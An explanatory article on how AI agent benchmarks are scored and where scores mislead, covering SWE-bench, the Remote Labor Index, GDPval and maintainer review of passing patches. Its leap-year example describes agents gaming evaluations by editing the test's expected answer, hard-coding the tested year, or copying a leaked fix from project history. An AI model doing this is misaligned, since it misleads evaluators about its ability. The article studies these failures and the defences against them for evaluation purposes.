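# What makes an evaluation of AI agents trustworthy

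## How an agent is scored and what a score can hide

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a web browser or a file editor. Unlike a chatbot that returns one answer to one question, an agent may open files, run a program, read the error message and try again, for minutes or hours. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts, and the usual score is the share of attempts that succeed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. An agent that passes a task has often done it, as the people making those decisions assume, but it can also pass because it found the answer ready-made or because the check could easily be satisfied without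 doing the task.

### One run, from task to score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python projects. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes what each task contains. The agent receives the bug report and the project's code from before the fix. It does not see the reference solution, which is the change the project's developers merged, the tests that came with that change, or the two lists of tests used for grading. "Fail-to-pass" tests fail because of the bug and should pass once it is fixed, while "pass-to-pass" tests passed before the fix and should still pass after it.

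A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a scaffold consisting of prompts that explain the job, a set of tools, and a control loop that executes each command the model writes and returns the result to it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always tests the model and the scaffold together. The agent works inside an environment, usually a container, which is an isolated copy of an operating system with the project's files in it. The model might search for a function's name, get back a list of files, open one and change a line. The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on time, steps or cost. Whatever it hands over at that point is the submission, in this case a patch (a list of changed lines).

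The grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. A grader can be a set of tests, a matching rule, a human or another language model. *SWE-bench* (2023), the paper behind the original benchmark, describes grading software that installs the project, adds the developers' tests, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The attempt succeeds only if every test on both lists passes. As *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains, a patch that repairs most of the bug therefore counts the same as no valid patch.

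The harness is everything around the model in a test run: the scaffold, the machine, the limits on time and tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and the grading software. The trajectory is the step-by-step record of what the agent wrote, did and saw. The log consists of the trajectory, the agent's instructions, its submission and the grader's decision.

Models behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators often repeat each task and average the results. The average is the wrong measure for an agent that has to get things right every time, such as a customer-service agent. For such agents, evaluators report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds at a task three times in four, its chance of three successes in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%. Suppose one agent always solves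 the same half of a benchmark's tasks and never the other half, while another solves every task half the time. Both average 50%, but at k = 3 the first still scores 50% and the second scores 12.5%.

### Why agents are harder to grade than multiple-choice answers

Grading a multiple-choice test means comparing each answer with a key. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) identifies two differences that make agents harder to evaluate. First, an agent needs tools and a working environment, any of which can break or leak an answer. Even files left over from an earlier attempt can help the next one. Second, the outcome has no fixed form. An agent can repair a program or fill in a spreadsheet correctly in many ways, and somebody has to write a check that accepts all of them and rejects everything else.

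An agent's own account of its work is also poor evidence. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that books travel and ends its run by saying that it has booked the flight. A grader should check whether the reservation is in the airline's database. There is no such database for a research report, so evaluators use human experts, who are slow and expensive, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that grades answers. An LLM judge can grade open-ended work, but its grades can vary between runs and need to be checked against human grades.

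### Four agents and one bug

Suppose a calendar program has a function that checks whether a year is a leap year. The function returns true for every year divisible by four, which is wrong for 1900 because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The project's test for 1900 fails, while its tests for 2023 and 2024 pass. Four agents get the same instruction to fix the bug. Their environment also contains the project's complete history in Git, the system programmers use to record changes. By an oversight, this history includes the later change in which the developers fixed the function.

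Agent A reads the function, works out the rule for centuries, rewrites the condition and runs the tests. Agent B leaves the function alone and changes the expected answer for 1900 in the test file from "no" to "yes". Agent C adds a line that makes the function return "no" for 1900, but the program still treats 2100 as a leap year. Agent D lists the project's later changes, finds the repair and copies it, producing a patch identical to A's.

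| Agent | Submission | Verdict with the test file as the agent left it | Verdict with a clean copy of the test file | Verdict of a grader that reads the code | What the trajectory contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct rule | Pass | Pass | Pass | Work on the function, then a test run |
| B | Old function, altered test | Pass | Fail | Fail | An edit to the expected answer |
| C | Exception for 1900 only | Pass | Pass | Fail | An edit that targets the tested year |
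| D | Correct rule | Pass | Pass | Pass | A search of later history, then a copy |

A careless grader runs whatever test file it finds and reports four successes out of four.

Protecting the test file catches B. The harness replaces the agent's version with a clean copy before running the tests, and the unrepaired function fails on 1900. Replacing the file is better than failing every agent that edits it, since good programmers often add tests along with a fix. The 2023 SWE-bench procedure adds the developers' tests before applying the agent's patch, so a patch that rewrote those files could in principle undo the protection, unless the harness strips out such edits. SWE-bench also hides its new tests from the agent during the run. This makes B's trick harder but does less against C, because a bug report usually includes the input that failed.

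Agent C passes the clean test file because its function returns the right answer for 1900. An extra test for 2100 would expose the special case. So would a grader, either a person or an LLM judge, that reads the submitted code and checks whether it does the job. The special case is obvious in a one-line patch but could be easy to miss in a patch of several hundred lines.

D's fix is correct, so neither a better test nor a closer reading of the code would reveal that the agent looked up the answer. Only the trajectory shows that. Because D looked the answer up, its success is not evidence that it can repair a bug when the fix isn't there to find. A reader also needs the instructions to judge whether D broke a rule. If they allowed the agent to consult the project's history, it didn't, and whoever built the task is at fault. More generally, Kirgis and colleagues argue that an evaluator reading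 logs must know everything the agent was told before labeling something reward hacking (raising the score by exploiting the grader, the environment or a forbidden shortcut).

Benchmark builders can also block these routes before the run starts. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, deletes the project's history, starts a fresh one with a single entry, and restores the original only for scoring. Its harness also blocks the internet, apart from an approved list of sites that supply software packages. These steps stop D. *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, collects the agent's files and grades them outside the agent's container, where the agent cannot reach the grader or the reference answers. This prevents B's kind of tampering. Neither approach stops C, because C only needs to know which input the test will use. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) describes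 a coding benchmark that combines several defences. The agent gets no history beyond the starting point, and the grading criteria enter the container only after the agent has stopped. The grader is itself an agent, which reads the transcript and the code changes and treats test results as evidence instead of as the score, so it has the information it needs to catch B and C.

The developers' repair may still have been in the model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. This differs from D's method, answer retrieval, because D found an existing solution during the run and its commands show how. A model that has memorized the repair can write it out without searching, and its trajectory may look much like A's.

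### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues express what should hold in any such test as two equivalences. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the skill that the benchmark is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if, and only if, the agent did the task. In symbols:

skill ⇔ task done ⇔ grader reports success

Each equivalence can fail in two directions, giving the agent either a success it did not earn (a false pass) or a failure it did not deserve (a false fail).

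For task validity, Zhu and colleagues cite a false pass from KernelBench, a benchmark in which agents write code for graphics processors. The harness did not clear the correct answers from the processor's memory, so a program could read them instead of computing them. They also cite a false fail from WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents. The websites limited the number of requests, which stopped agents from completing tasks regardless of their skill.

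Outcome validity fails when the grader's verdict is wrong. Incomplete tests produce false passes, as with C's exception for 1900. Rigid matching produces false fails. In CORE-Bench, agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and Anthropic describes a grader there that marked down the answer 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991 followed by more digits.

B and C therefore break outcome validity, which a better grader would fix. D breaks task validity even though the grader was right about it, and the fix is to remove the answer from the environment.

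No benchmark can literally satisfy "if and only if". An agent that solves a task three times in four doesn't clearly have or lack the skill, and no finite set of tests can rule out every wrong program. We can more usefully judge a real benchmark by how often each equivalence fails and whether the errors raise or lower scores.

### From a score to a decision

If both equivalences hold well enough, we can infer from a high score that an agent is capable. This is the first of three inferences that Kirgis and colleagues distinguish, and they call its soundness internal validity. People who buy or release agents need to make two more. One is from capability to usefulness in real work, and its soundness is external validity. For example, Agent A fixed a bug that somebody had already noticed, described and covered with a test. It may do much worse with a vague complaint from a customer, or write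 working code that no colleague would want to maintain.

The other inference is that a capable agent is safe to deploy. Pass-or-fail scores give little information about safety. If one coding agent fails because of a syntax error and another because it deleted an entire branch of the project, both get a zero. An agent can also get full marks for a right answer it reached by taking a step that the organization using it would never have allowed.

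Whether a problem affects internal or external validity depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a tight token budget that cuts an agent off in the middle of a cyberattack exercise. If the benchmark is supposed to measure general skill at such attacks, the budget makes the score wrong, which is a problem of internal validity. If it is supposed to measure only how this model performs in this scaffold on this budget, the score is right, but its external validity is in doubt because an attacker with more money may get quite different results.

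The outcome can decide an agent's score while people read trajectories to find out what the score means. Anthropic advises usually grading what the agent produced and not the path it took, because agents find valid routes that the designers never thought of. But it does not take scores at face value until somebody has looked into the evaluation and read some of the transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues argue that method matters because a benchmark exists to predict behaviour elsewhere. This seems right for D. An employer would be glad of a programmer who found the repair in the archive, but that method is useless on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

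We can therefore ask three questions of any benchmark. Do the tasks matter, meaning that someone would pay to have them done or suffer if an agent did them badly? Does a higher score reflect greater capability, or could it come from a leaked answer, a longer time limit or a better scaffold around the same model? Does the trajectory show that the agent solved the task? A benchmark can do well on one question and badly on another. For example, removing the history from the leap-year task, protecting its test file and adding a check for 2100 would mean that B, C and D all had to solve the task. But a high score would still matter very little to anyone, because most programming languages already come with a leap-year function.

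## The Remote Labor Index and GDPval as tests of paid work

One way to find tasks that matter is to use work that somebody has already paid for. Two benchmarks from 2025 do this across many kinds of jobs. The Remote Labor Index consists of projects that freelancers have completed. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. GDPval, from the AI developer OpenAI, consists of tasks that experienced professionals drew from their own jobs. At launch, the best agent completed 2.5% of the freelance projects, while the best model on GDPval matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. Someone deciding whether to give work to an agent would draw opposite conclusions from these two numbers.

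### Freelance projects judged as a client would judge them

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that need physical labour (local photography), take a long time to show results (search-engine optimization) or are hard to inspect in a web browser (back-end development). They posted a job ad for each of the remaining 43, offering to buy samples of past work. The 358 freelancers they hired supplied 550 projects, at an average of $41 each. The final benchmark, after several rounds of review and some additions from outside Upwork, has 240 projects in 23 categories.

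A project consists of the brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The agent gets the brief, the files and a list of file formats the judges can open, and has to complete the whole job. One project, shown in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, is to redesign a client's engagement ring around a differently cut stone and deliver a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in two colours of gold. The freelancers reported a median of 11.5 hours and $200 per project. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

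Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. They pass the agent's work if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three people judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards.

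The *Remote Labor Index* keeps 230 of its projects private. This protects the benchmark against contamination but prevents outsiders from checking most of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that reviews benchmarks, has a page on the index labeled "Not enough info".

### Tasks from 44 occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose occupations before tasks. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages, leaving out any in which less than 60% of the work was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

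For each occupation in GDPval, recruited professionals with at least four years of experience in it, and 14 on average, wrote 30 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional made, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or design file. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from a "gold" subset of 220, five per occupation.

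The median task in GDPval's gold subset takes a professional five hours. The mean is less clear, since the paper reports seven hours in its text and 9.5 in its table for the gold subset. Patwardhan and colleagues priced each task by multiplying its hours by the occupation's median hourly wage, which gives a median price of $175. GDPval's prices are therefore estimates, while most prices in the Remote Labor Index are what freelancers reported for real jobs.

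The judges, professionals from the same occupation, see the request and rank two or more unlabelled deliverables. One comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three people graded each one, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons with human work. The blinding was imperfect. Grok, xAI's model, occasionally referred to itself by name.

### The scores since launch

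The best score on the Remote Labor Index has risen a lot in about a year. The first five rows below come from Mazeika and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety. The number of projects is calculated from the percentage.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025 launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
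| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, confirms the figures up to Fable 5. The three highest scores come from a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, its announcement of the top-scoring model. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, dates that announcement to November 9, 2026 and attributes the two scores of about a fifth to Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A developer's table deserves somewhat more caution than the maintainers' results, particularly when the leading score is almost double the next one.

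The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% reflects changes in the harness as well as better models. Scale Labs describes a budget of $30 per project for its agents. For the three models it tested in 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. It gave them up to 24 hours of running time and a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and added a second agent that criticized each deliverable until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The harness already mattered in 2025, when GPT-5 completed four projects through a command line and two through a graphical desktop.

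On GDPval, OpenAI's models improved from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%. These results date from GDPval's launch, and developers have since replaced the models several times. Their closeness to Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index therefore doesn't show that the two benchmarks now agree.

### Why GPT-5 scored 39% on one and 1.7% on the other

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025, so the gap isn't just a matter of which models each team tried.

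Project size doesn't clearly explain why agents do worse on the Remote Labor Index than on GDPval. The median freelance project took more than twice as long as the median GDPval task, and GDPval win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. But when the Center for AI Safety later looked for the same pattern within the Remote Labor Index, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with the hours a human had needed. Agents still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, yet in minutes they can finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

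The kind of work seems to matter more than its length. In 2025 the agents' successes on the Remote Labor Index were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Many failures came from projects such as architecture and game development, where the agent had to look at or play what it had made to notice a mistake. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%, including an eight-second video where the client wanted eight minutes. GDPval also contains some video and design files, but Mazeika and colleagues say it mostly tests activities that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration.

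GDPval also supplies more context than the Remote Labor Index. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this context helps by cutting the prompts to 42% of their length on average, leaving out hints such as where in the reference files to find a number. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was missing. The Remote Labor Index's briefs come from real freelance jobs and probably leave out more than GDPval's requests, which several reviewers polished. The difference is one of degree, though, because the Remote Labor Index also excluded projects whose briefs and files weren't enough to do the work.

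The gap would probably be wider if both benchmarks asked their judges the same question. On GDPval, a deliverable loses whenever the expert prefers the human's, even if it is usable. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losses, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and they rated only about 29% bad or catastrophic. A client might well have accepted many of the rest. The Remote Labor Index fails work for "significantly lower quality", so a deliverable slightly worse than the freelancer's can still pass. However, its evaluators know which version is the human's, which could make them harsher. Asking GDPval's experts whether a client would accept the same deliverables would show how much the question matters.

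### What a win rate saves

A buyer cares less about the win rate than about the time or money it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled a professional who lets the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's working time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional needs alone. On the gold tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, so M was about 4.5 minutes. With w at 39%, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. A model that works 90 times faster makes the professional only 1.12 times faster.

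Under the same assumptions, a model has to win about 28% of the time before trying it saves any time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, so using it made the work slower. Professionals would often repair a weak draft instead of starting again, so in that respect the estimate understates the benefit of using a model. But it also overstates the benefit by leaving out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which experts saw in roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses.

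### How much of paid work benchmarks cover

Most agent benchmarks sample a much narrower range of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 of them, with 72,342 tasks, onto O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and what people do in them. A language model assigned a sample of 10,288 tasks to job families and skills. On 90 tasks checked by hand, the model and two human annotators agreed about 90% of the time.

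The tasks fall overwhelmingly in the "computer and mathematical" family, mostly as programming, although this family accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. An estimated 88% of management work is digital, but management gets only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. The corresponding figures for legal work are 70% and 0.3%. The benchmarks are similarly unbalanced in the skills they test. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, which together represent less than 5% of employment when jobs are weighted by how important each skill is to them.

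The 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the job families. GDPval alone covers 47.8%, a share matched only by GAIA, a test of general assistants. GDPval also covers more skills than any other benchmark of its kind. The Remote Labor Index covers 21.7%, but Wang and colleagues mapped only nine of its projects, so this figure is weak evidence of what the other 231 cover.

These counts may understate the attention software gets. To save money, Wang and colleagues took at most a few hundred tasks from most benchmarks. SWE-bench, which developers often cite, therefore contributes 300 tasks, the same number as a little-known test of office software. But they acknowledge that an agent that programs well can speed up work in other fields, since nearly all of them use software.

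They attribute the imbalance to convenience. Benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to state and check. A program comes with tests that a machine can run in seconds (though maintainers may still refuse code that passes), while a merger negotiation has no equivalent.

Putting a price on tasks doesn't by itself make a benchmark cover more kinds of work. SWE-Lancer, a 2025 benchmark by Miserendino and colleagues, reports performance in money, with a subtitle about whether leading models could earn $1 million from freelance software engineering. A buyer can interpret such a total more easily than a percentage of bugs fixed. But the tasks all come from one trade, and they cover only 8.7% of job families in the mapping by Wang and colleagues.

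### When weighting changes the ranking

Weighting projects by price can also change how agents rank. At the launch of the Remote Labor Index, Grok 4 completed five projects and GPT-5 completed four, but GPT-5's projects were worth more, at $1,180 against $858. Manus led on both measures. Its six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value, which is about half its automation rate of 2.5% because the agents mostly completed the cheaper jobs.

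A score can be weighted by wages in a similar way, by multiplying an agent's success rate in each occupation by that occupation's share of wages and adding the results. For example, if a benchmark has 80 programming tasks and 20 management tasks, but programmers earn 20% of all wages and managers earn 80%, the management tasks make up 80% of the weighting.

| | Programming (80 tasks) | Management (20 tasks) | All tasks equal | Weighted by wages |
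|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 60 solved (75%) | 4 solved (20%) | 64% | 31% |
| Agent M | 40 solved (50%) | 12 solved (60%) | 52% | 58% |

For agent P the weighted score is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 20%, or 31%. For agent M it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 60%, or 58%. P leads by 12 points when every task counts the same and trails by 27 when the weights are based on wages. P leads only if programming gets more than about 62% of the weight. Counting tasks equally gives programming 80%, only because the benchmark's builders wrote more programming tasks.

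Including the same number of tasks from each category gives every category equal weight, usually without anyone having deliberately chosen that weighting. GDPval uses wages to select its occupations but includes the same number of tasks from each, so an occupation with ten times the wage bill of another has no more influence on the score.

Wage weights also make the final score more sensitive to grading errors on some tasks than on others. In the example, each management task is worth 4% of the score and each programming task 0.25%, so a grading error on one management task changes the score as much as 16 errors in programming. The dollar ranking of Grok 4 and GPT-5 is similarly fragile because it depends on which nine projects they happened to complete. Reporting success rates by occupation, with enough tasks in each, would let readers apply whatever weights suit their decision.

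### Is a price a good measure of value?

Much valuable work is unpaid, including most care for children and elderly relatives, and low pay doesn't show that work is unimportant. Personal care is badly paid and largely missing from agent benchmarks, and weighting tasks by wages would give it even less weight. Some abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, matter because of the harm they could do, and the market for legitimate freelance work is a poor measure of their importance.

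Payment shows that somebody wanted a task done, but it doesn't show that unpaid tasks are worthless. Requiring payment is enough to exclude exercises such as writing a leap-year function, but not to decide what society should automate or which abilities a safety evaluation should test. For those decisions, evaluators need to weight tasks by something else, such as the number of people affected or the damage a failure would cause.

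### Can the judges be trusted?

On GDPval, two experts agreed 71% of the time. When new experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they judged its version better in about 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement comes from legitimate differences in taste about layout or style.

Suppose that every comparison has one right answer and each expert independently misses it at the same rate. Agreement of 71% then implies that each expert is wrong about 18% of the time. These errors move every score towards 50%, however many comparisons are made. Correcting for them would lower GPT-5's score from 39% to about 33%, which leaves nearly all of the gap with the Remote Labor Index.

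Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but that rate is high partly because the agents' scores were low. Two people who each passed a random 3% of deliverables without looking at them would agree about 94% of the time. On the harder question of which of two agents' deliverables was closer to completing the project or better made, evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. The majority vote gives better protection against wrong passes. If each evaluator independently passed 5% of failed projects, the majority would pass only about 0.7%. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every deliverable marked as a success. They expect agreement to fall as the agents' work gets more complex, so the 2025 figure shouldn't be applied to agents that pass a fifth or more of the projects.

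So far, replacing human graders with an LLM judge has made grading less accurate. The Center for AI Safety built a judge and tuned it until its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models it passed far too many projects: 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where humans passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Judging this work properly requires opening a 3D project and inspecting its geometry, which current agents do poorly, and a judge that only looks at the pictures can miss a render faked with an image generator. GDPval's automated grader came closer to human performance, agreeing with experts 66% of the time, but OpenAI still recommends human grading.

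### Work that doesn't arrive in a tidy package

Both benchmarks leave out much of what makes jobs difficult. The Remote Labor Index has no projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) expects progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness but argues that even high scores would not show that agents can do all the work of a digital profession.

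The agent gets the brief and all the files, so low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. An agent that fails with these materials will usually fail when it also has to find them. There are exceptions because the agent, unlike a freelancer, cannot ask the client about a confusing brief. A high score does not show whether the agent could have worked out what the client wanted.

Epoch AI tested this on its own work. It gave six models eleven tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools, and the graders applied the standards that Epoch expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and the 65% includes partial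 credit, so it isn't comparable with an automation rate, which gives no credit for an unfinished project. But newer models still don't meet the standard the institute sets for an employee. None of the six models in a later test on real Epoch tasks met it, including the one that scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

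## Code that passes its tests but maintainers would not merge

In a real software project, passing the tests is only one condition for accepting a change. A programmer submits the change as a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, decides whether to merge it into the main code. The maintainer wants the change to fix the bug without breaking anything else, and wants code that colleagues can read.

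*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is a study by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. Maintainers reviewed agent code that had already passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and they would have merged only about half of it, even after a correction for how often they rejected human work.

### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, which runs tests. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks, and agents pass them about as often as they pass the benchmark's tasks overall. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models, from the first Claude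 3.5 Sonnet (mid-2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025).

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference solutions and accepted only 68% of them, a figure METR uses as a baseline. Since they rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, they presumably reject some good work by agents too.

The maintainers knew that some patches came from humans but not which ones. They may have guessed, because the human patches were already part of the projects and AI-written code often has a recognizable style. If they recognized the human patches and judged them more leniently, the baseline is too high and the study exaggerates the gap. Maintainers also reviewed several fixes for the same bug, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

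The review was less realistic in other ways. The maintainers couldn't run the automated checks that a project normally runs on a pull request, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

### From test score to merge rate

The five models made 475 attempts at the 95 tasks and passed the tests on 265, or 56%. METR counts every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. On that basis, the merge rate was on average 34.9 percentage points below the test score, which puts it at about 21%. The conversion then takes two steps:

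share of passing patches merged = 21% ÷ 56% ≈ 38%

share relative to human patches = 38% ÷ 68% ≈ 55%

If a model scores 60% on the tests, we expect these maintainers would merge about 23% of its attempts, or 33% after the correction. METR's own estimate of the corrected gap is 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, so luck in the sample of patches is very unlikely to explain it. The "half" in METR's summary is the corrected figure. Without the correction, maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of passing patches, depending on the model, according to LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human*.

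Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers were wrong about every human patch they rejected, that they wrongly rejected good agent patches at the same rate, and that they never accepted a bad patch. Some of those human patches may fall short of a project's current standards. METR's error estimates also leave out the uncertainty in the baseline. With only 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the corrected gap between about 18 and 30 points.

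Taste doesn't explain the gap either. Maintainers rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and about 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. Fewer than 60% of the agents' passing patches met this lenient standard.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written for one particular change can be too strict for other valid fixes, so counting all failed patches as rejections could be unfair to agents. Among the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 bugs, the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one bug.

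### What the maintainers objected to

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke other code. The tests wrongly passed these patches, and better tests could catch them. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. For these, the tests correctly measured what they were designed to measure, but it is a mistake to treat a pass as a prediction that a maintainer would accept the patch. Kirgis and colleagues classify the whole finding as a problem of external validity, which fits the complaints about style better than the patches that left the bug in place.

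Maintainers' complaints varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also more often found that its passing patches didn't work. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet's merge rate, although many patches that would have failed the tests now passed and were faulted only for poor quality. Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

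METR had made a smaller comparison seven months earlier, in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The model passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't implement the main function correctly.

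Four rejections out of four is weak evidence, because if maintainers would merge half of such patches, all four would still be rejected about 6% of the time. The 2025 standard was also tougher, because patches needed tests and documentation. The changes were much bigger too, with the human versions averaging over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The later study is better evidence on the size of the gap, because it had actual maintainers review the patches, hid who had written each one, and measured how often the same reviewers rejected human work.

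### Does the score still track improvement?

A score that is too high can still show which models are better and how fast they are improving. METR estimates that the corrected merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score. The gap may therefore have widened, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. The result also depends on GPT-5. When METR kept only models that were the state of the art at release, which drops GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. The gap seemed to widen on Sphinx and pytest but not on scikit-learn.

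The gap between test scores and merge rates could widen even if newer models' passing code were no worse. If maintainers always merged 55% of passing patches, the gap would always be 45% of the test score. It would then grow from 14 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which passed 30 of the 95 tasks, to 30 points for Sonnet 4.5, which passed 63. That is about 12 points a year, close to what METR found. The data are therefore compatible with maintainers merging a constant share of passing patches, so that a ten-point rise in the test score adds five or six points to the merge rate.

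The ratio between how often code passes its tests and how often maintainers would merge it varies by model. METR also expressed results under both standards as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model is estimated to succeed half the time.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
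|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR trusts the difference in level but not the trend, because SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to estimate these horizons precisely. Still, GPT-5 did slightly better than Opus 4 on the tests and worse with the maintainers, so a lead of a point or two on the tests is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

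*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, concludes from the same merge rates that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It predicts each model's merge rate by fitting either a flat line or a rising line to the others. The flat line typically missed by about 10 percentage points (mean squared error 0.0100) and the rising line by about 11 (0.0129). With five models, that difference is far too small to tell slow progress from none.

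*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) compared code quality across generations more directly, testing Claude Sonnet 4 against Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek R1 against V3.2, on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version of the benchmark. The newer Claude model solved 133 tasks and the older one 108; for DeepSeek, the figures were 133 and 79. On the tasks that both models in a family solved, two programs that scan code for faults and maintenance problems found no consistent improvement. We would expect this if maintainers kept rejecting a similar share of passing code, although such scanners miss much of what maintainers care about.

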